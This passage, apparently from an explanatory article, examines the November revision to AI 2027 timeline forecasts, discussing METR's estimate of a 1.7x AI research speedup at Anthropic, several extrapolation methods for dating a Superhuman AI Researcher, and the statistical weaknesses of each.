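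The biggest weakness of using a constant percentage is that it assumes the acceleration in *AI 2027* will also happen, only later. Progress in the scenario speeds up because AI does more and more of the research. In August, AI's contribution to research was much further behind the scenario than most of the other things the group measured. The group said this was partly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the scenario.

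### The November revision

Three months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which put that contribution about five months ahead of *AI 2027* instead of behind it. Their August model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive inputs. The group had moved its December forecast later because it expected less help from AI, and it moved its November forecast much earlier because METR seemed to have found more.

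They again used several methods. Extending the recent growth in research taste (the ability to choose promising ideas) gave a date of July or September 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much work Claude leads gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. They also ran their full model many times and kept only the runs in which AI's speedup reached 1.7x by November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2x in May made the dates later, because the speedup was then growing more slowly than in most of the runs they had kept.

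The February date deserves the least trust. If a model assigns an event less than a 4% chance and the event happens, either something unlikely occurred or the model is wrong. Keeping only the few runs that match the event assumes that something unlikely occurred, and those runs may match for the wrong reasons. The group looked for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusion. Extending Anthropic's figures has a different weakness, because the share of tasks Claude leads can jump when its real contribution grows only a little. Nearly all the methods rely on METR's study or Anthropic's numbers, so their agreement on 2027 is no more independent than it was in August.

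The revision therefore depends mostly on one estimate of a change in slope. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3x. If AI caused 80% of that, its speedup would be 1.24x, within the range Greenblatt expected for the year. Infobae reports that METR also thought progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it is. The estimate also rose with each new set of models. According to thezvi, Anthropic put it at 1.5x or more in a report on one model and about 1.7x in a report on the next, before METR added unreleased models and got 1.9x. Later data points could lower it. METR saw no serious obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this because its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the study.

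Halving the estimate of AI's contribution a year ago makes the forecast earlier, because reaching the same speedup now from a lower start implies faster growth. One of the November methods, which extends the growth in the research speedup per ECI point, gives December 2027 if the staff's reports are accurate and July 2027 if AI made no meaningful difference until twelve months ago.

An advantage of the three-number method is that people can check its predictions soon. On Kokotajlo's August medians, coding uplift should reach 3x in January 2027, 5x in June and 9x in November. If it started from 1.2x with the same doubling time, it would reach only 1.4x in January and 1.8x in June. A trial comparing engineers' work with and without the newest models could easily distinguish 5x from 1.8x, even with the wide margins of error in METR's earlier trials.
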